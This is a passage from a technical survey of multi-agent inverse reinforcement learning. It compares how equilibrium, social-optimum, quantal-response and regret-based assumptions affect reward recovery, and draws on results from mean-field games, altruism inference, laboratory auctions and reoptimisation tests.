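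In the left-right model, both assumptions are correct. A planner splits the crowd evenly, and nobody then gains by changing sides. In the virus model, only the central-controller assumption is correct. Holding infections steady at a share $m$ of the population lowers the average person's reward by $0.315+0.5m$ per period, so a planner prefers to keep $m$ low, which requires many people to stay at home. But if only 1% are infected, a person who goes out has a 0.8% chance of catching an illness that lowers their total reward by about 3.3. Staying in lowers it by 0.5 per period, so each person would rather go out.

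The researchers trained both inferrers on 10 plays of each game. They then changed how actions affect states, for instance by making moves fail at random, and computed the social optimum under the true rewards and under each set of recovered rewards. The table shows how far each recovered optimum is from the true one, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

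| Model | Demonstrations | Policy: individual-level | Policy: population-level | Mean field: individual-level | Mean field: population-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Equilibrium | 0.305 | 1.130 | 0.464 | 1.510 |
| Malware | Equilibrium | 0.411 | 1.466 | 0.435 | 1.731 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Equilibrium | 7.089 | 7.550 | 2.932 | 3.112 |
| Virus | Social optimum | 1.544 | 1.892 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
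| Left-right | Social optimum | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.353 | 0.348 |

With equilibrium demonstrations, the population-level inferrer's policy error is more than three times as large in the investment and malware models. The error is only 6% larger in rock-paper-scissors, even though the planner's solution there is far from the equilibrium.

With social-optimum demonstrations, the two inferrers give similar results, as expected of a control. The individual-level inferrer has the lower policy error in the virus model, even though its assumption is wrong there. Chen and colleagues report that, under the original dynamics, both inferrers came close to expert behaviour in these two models, but the individual-level one needed fewer plays.

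That advantage comes largely from how the methods use the data. Each play gives the individual-level method 100 trajectories, one per agent. The population-level method averages these into a single trajectory of the whole population, so 10 plays give the individual-level method 1,000 examples and the population-level method only 10. In this experiment, the methods therefore differed in the form of their data as well as in their solution concept. They also differed in how they treated noise, since the individual-level method replaces exact best responses with logit responses at precision 1.

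Scoring both methods by the social optimum keeps the solver fixed, which makes the comparison cleaner. But equilibrium data often can't identify the parts of the individual-level rewards that determine the social optimum. In the investment model, the social optimum depends on the loss from average quality, and the demonstrations contain no information about that loss. A good score there must depend partly on what value the neural network that represents the rewards happens to give it.

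The sizes of the numbers are also hard to interpret, because the listed returns don't match the games as described. In rock-paper-scissors a player can average at most 1 per period, or about 39.5 in total over a discounted 50-period game, yet the paper lists an expert return of 94.3. In the left-right model the best possible return is about −20, but the paper lists −0.518. The deviations may therefore be on a different scale too.

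*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by an overlapping team, lists the same five policy errors that the table above gives for the individual-level method, rounded to two decimals, but presents them as results for a different algorithm on different demonstrations. At least one of the two papers has probably mislabelled some results.

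The companion paper gives some support to the ranking. Its main experiment used demonstrations from a noisy equilibrium, which matches neither method's assumption exactly, and scored the recovered rewards by an individual agent's best response instead of a planner's solution. After a change of dynamics, the individual-level method again had the lower policy error in the investment model (0.78 against 1.06) and the malware model (0.73 against 1.54). Its error was also lower in the virus model, but slightly higher in the other two.

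The battle game is a larger test, in which two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. Each agent gets 5 for a kill, 0.2 for hitting an opponent and −1 for being hit, with small penalties for moving and for attacking an empty square. Attacking also carries a larger penalty when an agent's comrades are far away, so the reward depends on the mean field. In one version agents keep their own rewards, and in the other each gets its army's average. Chen and colleagues report that the population-level method performed far from expert level when agents kept their own rewards, and that the individual-level method needed fewer plays in both versions. The experts came from a multi-agent learning algorithm, so their behaviour may only approximate either solution concept.

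Recent papers develop the two assumptions separately. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues assume an equilibrium in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), and note that the population-level approach requires agents to share a common reward. Cao, Li and Wang assume a social optimum in *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026), and show that many different cost functions reproduce the same expert behaviour. Both papers use demonstrations that satisfy their own assumption, so neither measures the error that would result if that assumption were wrong.

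### Between selfishness and teamwork

Real agents may care partly about others. Carmona and colleagues study games in which each player's cost mixes a selfish part with a social part. They prove that, under a condition that broadly means agents dislike crowding, the population's cost at equilibrium never rises as the social part grows.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn a similar scale into an inference problem. Each agent $i$ in a group of $n$ has an intrinsic reward $r^i$ and an altruism level $\alpha^i$, and acts on the combined reward

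$$R^i(s,a)=r^i(s,a^i)+\frac{\alpha^i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r^k(s,a^k).$$

An altruism level of 0 means the agent is selfish. If everyone's level is $n-1$, all agents maximise the same total, and if everyone's level is −1, the game is zero-sum. The inferrer has to recover both $r^i$ and $\alpha^i$.

Data A from the narrow bridge, where each driver goes 20% of the time, shows how much the altruism level can matter. If both drivers have altruism level $\alpha$ and play a Nash equilibrium, the indifference condition for the crash cost $c$ becomes

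$$0.8-0.2\,c\,(1+\alpha)=0.2\,\alpha,\qquad c=\frac{4-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The same behaviour implies a crash cost of 4 if the drivers are selfish, 1.5 if each cares equally about both, and about 5.7 if they are slightly spiteful, with each giving the other's reward a weight of −0.25. The solution concept is Nash equilibrium in all three cases.

Fully altruistic agents still differ from a central controller because they choose separately and may fail to coordinate. Two altruistic drivers can therefore produce data A, which a central controller never would. Two stag hunters who each care only about their combined reward can also get stuck hunting hare, because their total of 6 would drop to 3 if one of them switched alone. Villin and Dimitrakakis model agents at every altruism level as playing a quantal response equilibrium. They describe this equilibrium as unique for given rewards, but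 the stag hunt at precision 4 has three such equilibria.

Watching one pair of drivers isn't enough to tell altruism from crash cost, but watching a driver with different partners can be. Suppose one driver has a crash cost of 1.5 and an altruism level of 1, and another is selfish with a crash cost of 4. With a partner whose crash cost is 1.5, both are indifferent between going and yielding when the partner goes 20% of the time. With a partner whose crash cost is 6.5, the altruistic driver is indifferent at 10%, because a crash would hurt this partner more, while the selfish driver is still indifferent at 20%.

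Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. Suppose there are $n+1$ agents and the observer sees each one in two different groups of $n$. Then the observer can recover every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant if and only if each agent's two groups lead to sufficiently different state transitions. (Formally, a matrix built from the transition probabilities in the two groups must have rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.) Adjusting the intrinsic rewards could hide an error in an agent's altruism level in one group, but the same adjustment would not work in the other.

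The proof assumes that the agents play an exact quantal response equilibrium with a known precision, that they know one another's intrinsic rewards, and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone. The last assumption is strong for people, who may treat friends and strangers differently. If an agent's altruism changed with the group, comparing groups would no longer separate altruism from intrinsic reward in the same way.

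### Testing the altruism model

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods. The direct method computes how likely the demonstrations are if agents play a quantal response equilibrium. The policy-based method first estimates the agents' policies and then favours rewards under which each policy is close to a logit response to the others. This second method still assumes a quantal response equilibrium, though less strictly, because its measure of closeness is perfect exactly when the policies form one. Villin and Dimitrakakis nevertheless present it as free of a behavioural assumption.

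They tested both on random three-player games with 512 states and five actions, in which four agents could form four different groups. All methods received 200 trajectories in total. The demonstrations came from quantal response equilibria, so the behavioural model was correct. Random guessing would give an altruism error of 1.

| Method | Altruism error, several groups | Altruism error, one group |
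|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two existing multi-agent methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to the altruism model but did not extend them to several groups. For the policy-based method, using several groups cut the altruism error by a factor of about 15 and the error in intrinsic rewards by a factor of about 7.

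The direct method did well even with one group, where the rewards in theory remain ambiguous. Its priors and its behavioural model, which exactly matched the source of the data, probably helped. The method was less reliable in a second set of games with four players, where its performance declined as the number of trajectories grew.

The second experiment used a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. Three chefs worked in pairs. One liked delivering dishes, one liked cooking, and one liked both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the chefs' rewards from 1,000 trajectories, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism level to values from −8 to 8. They compared the remaining chef's results with its results when the AI partner knew the true rewards.

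| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Error in the chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-based, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With MAMQL's rewards, raising the AI partner's altruism level didn't make the chef better off, and sometimes made the chef worse off, because the partner was acting on an inaccurate estimate of the chef's reward. Most of the improvement over MAMQL came from the additional pairs. Changing the method while keeping one pair reduced the error in the chef's value from 0.450 to 0.330, and observing all three pairs then reduced it to 0.025.

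Villin and Dimitrakakis let the altruism level vary in every method, so their results don't show how much harm a wrong fixed value would do. Rerunning the policy-based method with the level fixed at 0, and then at $n-1$, would compare the selfish and team assumptions with the same data, noise model and prior on intrinsic rewards.

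## Exact and noisy best responses: simulated agents and human bidders

Villin and Dimitrakakis varied how much agents cared about one another but always assumed that the agents made logit errors at a known precision. That assumption also affects the inferred rewards, because it determines what a rare action implies about an agent's rewards.

Suppose an agent faces the same choice 1,000 times while the other agents' behaviour stays constant, and it takes its usual action 999 times. Under exact equilibrium, the one exception is also a best response, so the two actions must be worth the same on average. Under a logit response with precision 1, the exception is a mistake, worth about 6.9 less on average than the usual action. With two exceptions, the inferred difference falls to about 6.2 under the logit response but stays at zero under exact equilibrium.

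If the agent always takes the same action, exact equilibrium implies only that this action is at least as good as the others. A logit method gives no finite estimate in this case, because a larger reward gap between this action and the others always makes the data more likely. The method therefore needs a prior or a limit on the size of the rewards.

### Scale and precision

Logit behaviour reveals only the product of the rewards and the precision, and more data of the same kind cannot separate the two. Researchers often set the precision to 1, so the reward that the algorithm returns is this product.

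This is harmless for some purposes. If a designer solves the game again for a logit equilibrium at the same assumed precision, the two errors cancel. Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive number also doesn't change the Nash equilibria.

The scale of the rewards matters once someone adds them together. Suppose two drivers have identical preferences, but one is twice as precise. Inferring both drivers' rewards at precision 1 makes the more precise driver's rewards look twice as large, so a planner who maximises the total gives double weight to the driver who makes fewer mistakes. Similarly, if the inferred rewards are twice their true size, the planner will think a toll of known size matters half as much to the drivers as it does.

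To find the precision, an observer needs to see how behaviour responds to a known change in rewards. If paying an agent 1 to take an action raises the log-odds of that action by 0.5 while everyone else behaves as before, the precision is 0.5. The other agents will usually react, so the observer must also account for how their reactions change the value of each action.

### Responding to what the others actually do

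In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) developed MA-AIRL, a noisy-response method for games too large for linear programmes. They argue that methods based on Nash or correlated equilibrium may work poorly with imperfect experts, because those concepts don't allow for suboptimal actions.

Their solution concept, the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium, comes from an imagined process in which the agents take turns revising their actions. Each agent makes a logit response to the others' current actions. The share of time spent on each joint action eventually settles down, and those shares are the equilibrium. In a one-step game, the process is the log-linear learning that favoured hare in the stag hunt.

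A quantal response equilibrium also uses logit responses, but each agent responds to the others' average behaviour, and all agents choose independently. In this equilibrium, both hunters in the stag hunt at precision 1 go for stag less than 1% of the time. In Yu and colleagues' equilibrium, both go for stag 11% of the time, both go for hare 81% of the time, and they fail to match in the remaining 8%. The turn-taking process also has only one long-run outcome, so Yu and colleagues' solution concept includes its own equilibrium selection rule. At precision 4, the stag hunt has three quantal response equilibria, but the turn-taking process leads both hunters to choose hare almost always.

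For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues apply the process in each state, working backwards from the last step and using Q-values that include a bonus for randomness.

There is usually no simple formula for the long-run shares, so the likelihood of a joint action is hard to compute. MA-AIRL instead aims to maximise a pseudolikelihood, which multiplies together the probability of each agent's action given what the others actually did. In logarithms, this is

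$$\sum_t\sum_i \log \pi^i(a_t^i\mid a_t^{-i},s_t).$$

Each term is a logit formula with precision set to 1. Yu and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches a maximum of the full likelihood, given enough data from their equilibrium.

Maximising the pseudolikelihood doesn't guarantee recovering the true rewards. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the players revise their choices in random order, all four outcomes are equally common in the long run. The pseudolikelihood is then highest for rewards that make both players indifferent between heads and tails, although each of them wants to win. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' logit rules may not be consistent with any single joint distribution. The rules are consistent with one when all agents share the same reward.

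A different problem arises when demonstrators act independently, as the drivers do in data A from the bridge. Because one driver's action gives no information about the other's, the pseudolikelihood with all rewards free gives the same result as the noisy central controller, with going worth 1.39 less than yielding and no extra penalty for a crash. Both methods can be called "logit", but quantal response at the same precision, given the known reward for crossing alone, gave a crash penalty of 10.9.

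### MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL on the same demonstrations

In large games, even the pseudolikelihood requires a sum over every possible course of play. MA-AIRL avoids this by training a policy and a discriminator for each agent. The discriminator estimates whether an action came from the demonstrations or from the policy, using the formula

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+q},$$

where $q$ is the policy's probability of the action and $f$ is a learned function. Once the policy matches the expert, $f$ approximates how much better each action is than the expert's average. Yu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward estimate and a term for "shaping", meaning bonuses for reaching a state that the agent pays back on leaving it. Shaping changes the rewards without changing the incentives.

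"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, an imitation method from 2018 that assumes Nash equilibrium, on three simulated tasks. In navigation, three agents cooperate to reach three landmarks. In communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In keep-away, an adversary tries to stop an agent from reaching its target. The experts learned from the true rewards, and both methods received 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each.

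The table gives the correlation between recovered and true rewards. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

| Task | Pearson: MA-GAIL | Pearson: MA-AIRL | Spearman: MA-GAIL | Spearman: MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
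| Keep-away (average of both agents) | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

MA-AIRL's rewards are closer to the truth in every task, but the noisy equilibrium may not be the reason. MA-GAIL's discriminator doesn't have the special form above. When its policy imitates the experts perfectly, their behaviour is indistinguishable, so the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, which contains no information about the rewards. Yu and colleagues tracked the Pearson correlation during training in the navigation task. MA-GAIL's started high and then fell sharply, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. MA-GAIL assumed Nash equilibrium throughout, so that assumption alone can't explain the fall.

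The communication task also shows that good imitation doesn't imply good reward recovery. The experts' average return was −12.71, and the learned policies scored −12.73 with MA-AIRL and −12.81 with MA-GAIL. Despite these similar returns, the Pearson correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.848 for MA-AIRL and 0.612 for MA-GAIL.

It is also unclear whether either method's assumed solution concept matched the experts' behaviour. The experts were trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm, and Yu and colleagues don't report whether the experts' behaviour was closer to a Nash equilibrium or to the noisy equilibrium. In the two cooperative tasks, the agents shared a reward, so even a central-controller assumption might have worked well. An experiment to isolate the effect of the solution concept would have to keep MA-AIRL's discriminator and shaping term and change only the response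 rule.

The correlations also can't show whether a precision of 1 was right, because rewards ten times too large would still correlate perfectly with the true ones.

### Averaging over the other agents

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAMQL, one of the methods Villin and Dimitrakakis later adapted. MAMQL trains without a discriminator. For each agent, it learns Q-values averaged over the other agents' policies and assumes a logit response to those averages. The paper credits this condition to Yu and colleagues, but it has the form of a quantal response equilibrium, because the agents respond to one another's average behaviour rather than to their actual actions.

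They tested it in three simulated environments:

- In Gems, two agents each get 1 for a gem of their own colour, and purple gems are worth six times as much but require both agents to stand on purple gems at the same moment.
- In Overcooked, two cooks each get 10 whenever either of them delivers a soup.
- At a road intersection, four cars each get 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision.

The next table gives the average returns of the learned policies. For Gems, it shows the first agent's return.

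| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Multi-agent IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MA-AIRL never beat behaviour cloning, which copies the experts' actions without inferring rewards. Since MA-AIRL came close to expert performance in Yu and colleagues' own tests, the poor results here probably come from training difficulties more than from a wrong assumption about how the experts behaved.

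Multi-agent IQ-Learn is a more useful comparison. It shares MAMQL's basic training objective, but its Q-values depend on every agent's actual action, while MAMQL averages its Q-values over the other agents' actions. MAMQL did better in all three environments. That could mean averaging describes the experts better, but averaging also gives the network a much simpler function to learn.

Haynam and colleagues also report that MAMQL's mean squared error on the recovered rewards was 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. Unlike correlation, mean squared error increases when rewards have the right pattern but the wrong scale, so part of that gap could come from differences in scale.

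### Bidders whose values the experimenter chose

Haynam and colleagues note that human biases may not fit a logit model. This is hard to test because we rarely know people's true rewards. Laboratory auctions partly solve this problem. The experimenter assigns each bidder a value for the item and pays the winner that value minus the price, so researchers can infer the values from the bids and check them against the assigned ones.

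Bajari and Hortacsu (2005), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, compared several models of bidding in this way. The numbers below come from their 2003 working paper of the same title. They used an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin in which 18 MBA students, in three groups of six, bid in a series of auctions. In each auction, every student received a new value between $0 and $30, with all amounts equally likely. The highest bidder won and paid their own bid. Students wrote down one bid in case there were three bidders and another in case there were six.

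In the Nash equilibrium for identical bidders who care only about expected profit, everyone bids two-thirds (67%) of their value when there are three bidders and five-sixths (83%) when there are six. The students bid more, typically about 81% of their value with three bidders and 88% with six.

To infer values under Nash equilibrium, let $G(b)$ be the share of bids below $b$, $g(b)$ the density of bids at $b$, and $N$ the number of bidders. A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit. At the best bid, these effects balance, which gives

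$$v=b+\frac{G(b)}{(N-1)\,g(b)}.$$

If everyone bids a fixed fraction of their value, this simplifies to 1.5 times the bid with three bidders and 1.2 times the bid with six. The students departed from equilibrium in both cases, bidding 81% and 88% of their value, so the estimates are about 22% too high with three bidders but only about 6% too high with six.

Bajari and Hortacsu compared the estimated and true distributions of values. One of their measures is the largest difference, at any amount, between the estimated and true shares of values below that amount, so 0 means a perfect match.

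| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Nash, identical bidders | Gap of 0.18 with three bidders and 0.05 with six |
| Nash, bidders differ | Gap of 0.04 with three bidders and 0.08 with six |
| Nash, risk-averse bidders | Among the best in both cases, with risk aversion set by hand |
| Best response to bids seen so far | Values too low with three bidders and too high with six |
| Quantal response | Last overall |

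The risk-averse model did well, but its estimates of risk aversion were implausible in two of the three groups, so Bajari and Hortacsu set risk aversion to 0.5, a figure based on earlier experiments. They would choose the Nash model in which bidders differ.

The quantal response model did badly partly because many bidding mistakes cost almost nothing. If five rivals bid as Nash equilibrium predicts, a $10 bid wins only about 1% of the time, so a bidder with a value of $1 who bids $10 expects to lose about 9 cents. A logit model predicts that such a bidder might make almost any low bid, including one above their value, so a low bid reveals little about the bidder's value. In reality, nobody bid above their value.

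Rewards are again hard to separate from noise, but in a different way. Bids are in dollars, so the scale of the rewards is known, but the distribution of values isn't. Bajari and Hortacsu explain that data from one type of auction can't identify both that distribution and the precision, because exact equilibrium alone can account for the bids. They could estimate both only because the number of bidders changed while the distribution of values stayed the same.

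The quantal response model differed from the best Nash models in other ways besides its noise. It treated the bidders as identical, so the closest comparison is with the Nash model for identical bidders, which still outperformed it. The quantal response model also assumed that values were spread evenly between two unknown limits, which was true in this experiment and should have helped. Among the Nash models, allowing bidders to differ reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.04 with three bidders, without changing the solution concept.

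Even the assigned "true" values may be incomplete. Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that some students enjoyed winning, and they estimated one student's values at 1.23 times the assigned amounts. If enjoyment of winning accounts for the difference, the estimate of that student's reward was correct and the assigned values left out part of it.

### Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed a weaker assumption in 2015. As Nisan and Noti (2016) explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, the idea is that someone who plays repeatedly learns to do about as well as the best single action they could have repeated throughout. They need not be in equilibrium with anyone. For a bidder who bids $b_t$ in auction $t$, the regret at a possible value $v$ is

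$$\mathrm{Reg}(v)=\max_b\sum_t U(b,b_t^{-i}\mid v)-\sum_t U(b_t,b_t^{-i}\mid v),$$

where $U$ is the bidder's profit and $b_t^{-i}$ are the others' bids. The method calculates this for every possible value and picks the value with the lowest regret.

For example, suppose the winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid, and the highest rival bid alternates between 4 and 8. A bidder who always bids 6 wins every other auction at a price of 4. This bidder should have bid lower if the item is worth less than 4 to them, and higher if it is worth more than 8. Any value from 4 to 8 gives zero regret, so these data only narrow the value to that range. More varied rival bids would narrow it further.

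In the bridge example, this method gives a crash penalty of 4 for data A, the same as Nash equilibrium. For data B, where the drivers take turns, every penalty of at least 1 gives the same minimum regret. The observer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the drivers choose independently or follow a signal.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to Microsoft's advertising auctions, where they didn't know the advertisers' true values. Nisan and Noti did know the true values in their data, which came from an earlier experiment with 120 people. In groups of five, participants competed for advertising positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes and could change their bids at any time. Each had a fixed value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half the groups used the VCG payment rule, under which bidding one's true value is always a best response. The others used GSP, a common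 rule in online advertising, under which the best bid depends on the other bids.

The participants never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more often as the game went on, even under VCG. Nisan and Noti estimated each participant's value from the second half of the game and calculated the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the true value.

| Payment rule | Assumption about bidders | Error |
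|---|---|---|
| VCG | Low regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | True value plus random error | 23.38% |
| GSP | Low regret | 25.51% |
| GSP | Best response to the distribution of others' bids | 28.94% |
| GSP | A particular Nash equilibrium in each auction | 30.60% |

Under GSP, the regret method's advantage over the Nash method was statistically significant at the 5% level, but its advantage over the best-response method was not.

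The poor fit of the Nash assumption was detectable in this experiment. The bids in only 13.3% of the GSP auctions were consistent with the assumed equilibrium for any set of values. For the rest, Nisan and Noti followed standard practice and adjusted the bids by the smallest amount that made them fit the equilibrium. The adjustments were fairly small, but the final estimates alone would not show that most of the auctions had needed them.

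The errors varied much more between people than between methods. Under VCG, both methods had errors of about 40% for participants with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. Low-value participants kept bidding too much, perhaps out of frustration at winning only the worst positions. In the second half of the game, they lost more than half of the profit that the best fixed bid would have earned. Under GSP, all three methods overestimated the values of the three lowest-value groups on average, so changing the solution concept didn't remove the main error.

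The two methods gave different answers even though their VCG totals were nearly identical. The regret method overestimated low values and underestimated the highest, a pattern that was much less clear in the average bids. Averaging the two estimates for each person reduced the error to 21.73%.

Nisan and Noti then relaxed the assumption that people minimise regret perfectly. They averaged over all possible values, giving more weight to those with lower regret, which significantly improved the estimates. In *A “Quantal Regret” Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), they developed this into a model where people are more likely to produce sequences of actions with lower regret. They tested it on the same advertising auctions and on two-player games with two actions per player, and found it consistently more precise than the earlier methods.

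Assuming noisy bids therefore helped in Nisan and Noti's auctions, whereas the noisy model came last in Bajari and Hortacsu's. One likely reason is the amount of data for each value. Nisan and Noti's participants kept the same value for all 750 auctions used in the estimates, so mistakes could average out. Bajari and Hortacsu's students received a new value in every auction, and the analysis had only two bids per value.

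### Demonstrators who are still learning

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied how much a learner's behaviour can reveal about its rewards. In their setting, a single agent tries actions and observes their rewards, while an observer sees only the actions.

They first assume only that the agent's average regret eventually falls to zero. An observer can then learn which action is best but can't be sure of learning anything else. Their proof uses an agent that always takes the same action. This agent has no regret if all actions are equally good, and also none if its action is the only one worth anything, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two cases.

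This is consistent with the auction results. Nisan and Noti knew the auction rules and had to infer only one number per person, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow any reward for each action. Because the other bidders' bids kept changing, people also faced many different choices, and each choice could help narrow down that number.

A learner that makes logit choices reveals more about its rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent's reward estimates approach the true rewards and that it chooses by logit response to those estimates at a fixed precision. The observer infers the rewards by taking logarithms of the action frequencies so far and dividing by the precision, which must be known. Early exploration distorts the frequencies, but its influence fades with more data, and the average error shrinks towards zero. This can be slow if some actions are very rare.

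*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) extends inference from learning behaviour to several agents. In its model, each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, the agent updates the scores using what each action would have earned against the others' actual choices, and then makes a logit response to the scores. DIML searches for the payoffs that make the whole sequence of actions most likely.

Agents' behaviour while they learn can provide information that a single equilibrium doesn't. As they adapt, each agent faces changing behaviour from the others, and an observer at the bridge needed this variation to distinguish the cost of a crash from the gain of crossing alone. An and Du prove that, for logit responses with known precision, the choice probabilities identify the payoff differences between an agent's actions for each combination of the others' actions. If the precision is unknown,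 the probabilities identify these differences only up to scale.

An and Du tested DIML on simulated games with congestion charges, public goods or randomly generated payoffs, with up to 300 agents. They also ran a version with incorrect settings for the learning rule, such as the wrong precision. In the four-agent game with random payoffs, the incorrect version's payoff estimates got worse during training, while the correct version had the lowest error of all the methods. When the agents' learning settings changed, the incorrect version also predicted poorly in every game where they tested it.

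A wrong precision can cause this failure without affecting the fit. If DIML assumes twice the true precision, halving all the payoffs and initial scores gives the same probability for every action. The error appears only when someone uses those payoffs to predict agents whose precision is known. An and Du's test therefore shows the harm from wrong settings within the right kind of learning rule. They didn't run a method that assumes equilibrium on the same data, so their results don't measure how much accuracy an observer would lose by treating learning agents as if they had reached equilibrium.

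## What recovered rewards do when optimised again in new conditions

Ambiguity about the reward and a wrong solution concept can both stay hidden until someone solves the game again under new conditions, such as a different partner or starting position. Separating the losses they cause is useful because more varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity but can't correct a wrong solution concept.

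### The same players in the same game

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) turns a game with $N$ players into $N$ single-agent problems. Its method, IESAR, infers each player's reward by fixing the other players' policies to those shown in the demonstrations and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes Nash equilibrium but never has to solve the game during inference, so it doesn't matter whether the game has one equilibrium or several.

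Its guarantee rests on a condition called utility matching. While the other players keep to their demonstrated policies, a player's reoptimised policy must earn within $\varepsilon$ of what the demonstrated policy earns, under every reward function in the class considered. The demonstrations are then an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium under the recovered rewards. For one-step games, Fu and colleagues prove a more useful bound on regret under the true rewards, which are unknown. If the demonstrations have a regret of at most $\delta$ under the true rewards, the reoptimised policies have a regret of at most $2N\varepsilon+\delta$.

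Utility matching is hard when players randomise. For example, given data A from the bridge, a single-agent inferrer assigns equal value to going and yielding. A solver could then return "always go" for both drivers, who would crash every time.

The stronger guarantee also fails in most Markov games, because it requires that no player can affect another's state transitions. In those games the method must first estimate the other players' policies, usually by copying them from the data, and errors in the copies add up. Suppose two players have rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and each copied policy is wrong by 1%. The bound allows an extra error of 4 in a return that is at most 10.

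Fu and colleagues tested IESAR on a two-player version of Keep-Away, in which an adversary tries to push an agent away from a landmark. The experts learned from the true rewards until they were close to a Nash equilibrium. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Largest regret | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
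| MA-GAIL | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| IESAR | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |
| Random play | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |

Fu and colleagues call the three learning methods roughly equivalent. That is fair if only regret matters, but player 1 loses an average of 2.66 under IESAR. The standard deviation across the ten runs is 1.90, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the regret figures are accurate, IESAR's players have settled on a different near-equilibrium that is worse for player 1. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria give a player the same value, but the adversary here gets an extra reward for being near the landmark. However, the figures may be too low, because Fu and colleagues estimate regret by improving each policy in small steps, which can miss a much better policy that is very different from the current one.

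A wrong solution concept does not explain the loss, because the experts were close to a Nash equilibrium and both IESAR and MA-GAIL assume one. The loss must have another cause, as in Lin and colleagues' grid games, where B lost value even with accurately recovered rewards. Behaviour cloning, which infers no rewards, did as well as either method, so copying the players may be enough if conditions stay the same.

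### New partners

To show what can go wrong with new partners, Fu and colleagues use Chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection and each either swerves or goes straight. The demonstrations contain a single outcome, where the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. The table lists the first driver's payoff first. (The true payoffs printed in the paper make sense only with the column player's payoff read first, since otherwise the driver who swerves would be the one who gains.)

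| Outcome | True payoffs | Recovered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | 0.255, −0.233 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | −1, 1 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 1, −1 | −0.245, −0.233 |
| Both go straight | −10, −10 | −0.245, 0.267 |

Solving the game with the recovered payoffs reproduces the demonstrated outcome, with zero regret under the true payoffs. But the recovered payoffs no longer contain the conflict, because the first driver likes swerving, the second likes going straight, and neither cares what the other does.

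If the second driver meets someone new who always goes straight, the second driver goes straight too under the recovered payoffs, and both get −10. Swerving would have given the second driver −1, so the regret is 9. If the first driver meets someone who always swerves, the first driver still swerves under the recovered payoffs, for a regret of 1.

The Nash assumption was correct, so these losses come from ambiguity. Fu and colleagues also required each driver's reward to ignore the other's action, so it could not represent a crash. A reward that depended on both actions could represent the true payoffs, but the demonstrations would give no reason to choose them.

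Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt had the same problem, since rewards that fitted mutual stag hunting could remove the hare equilibrium. The problem grows with the number of players. In a one-step game where each player has four actions, an equilibrium in which no one randomises restricts 4 of a player's 16 rewards if there are two players, but only 4 of 256 if there are four.

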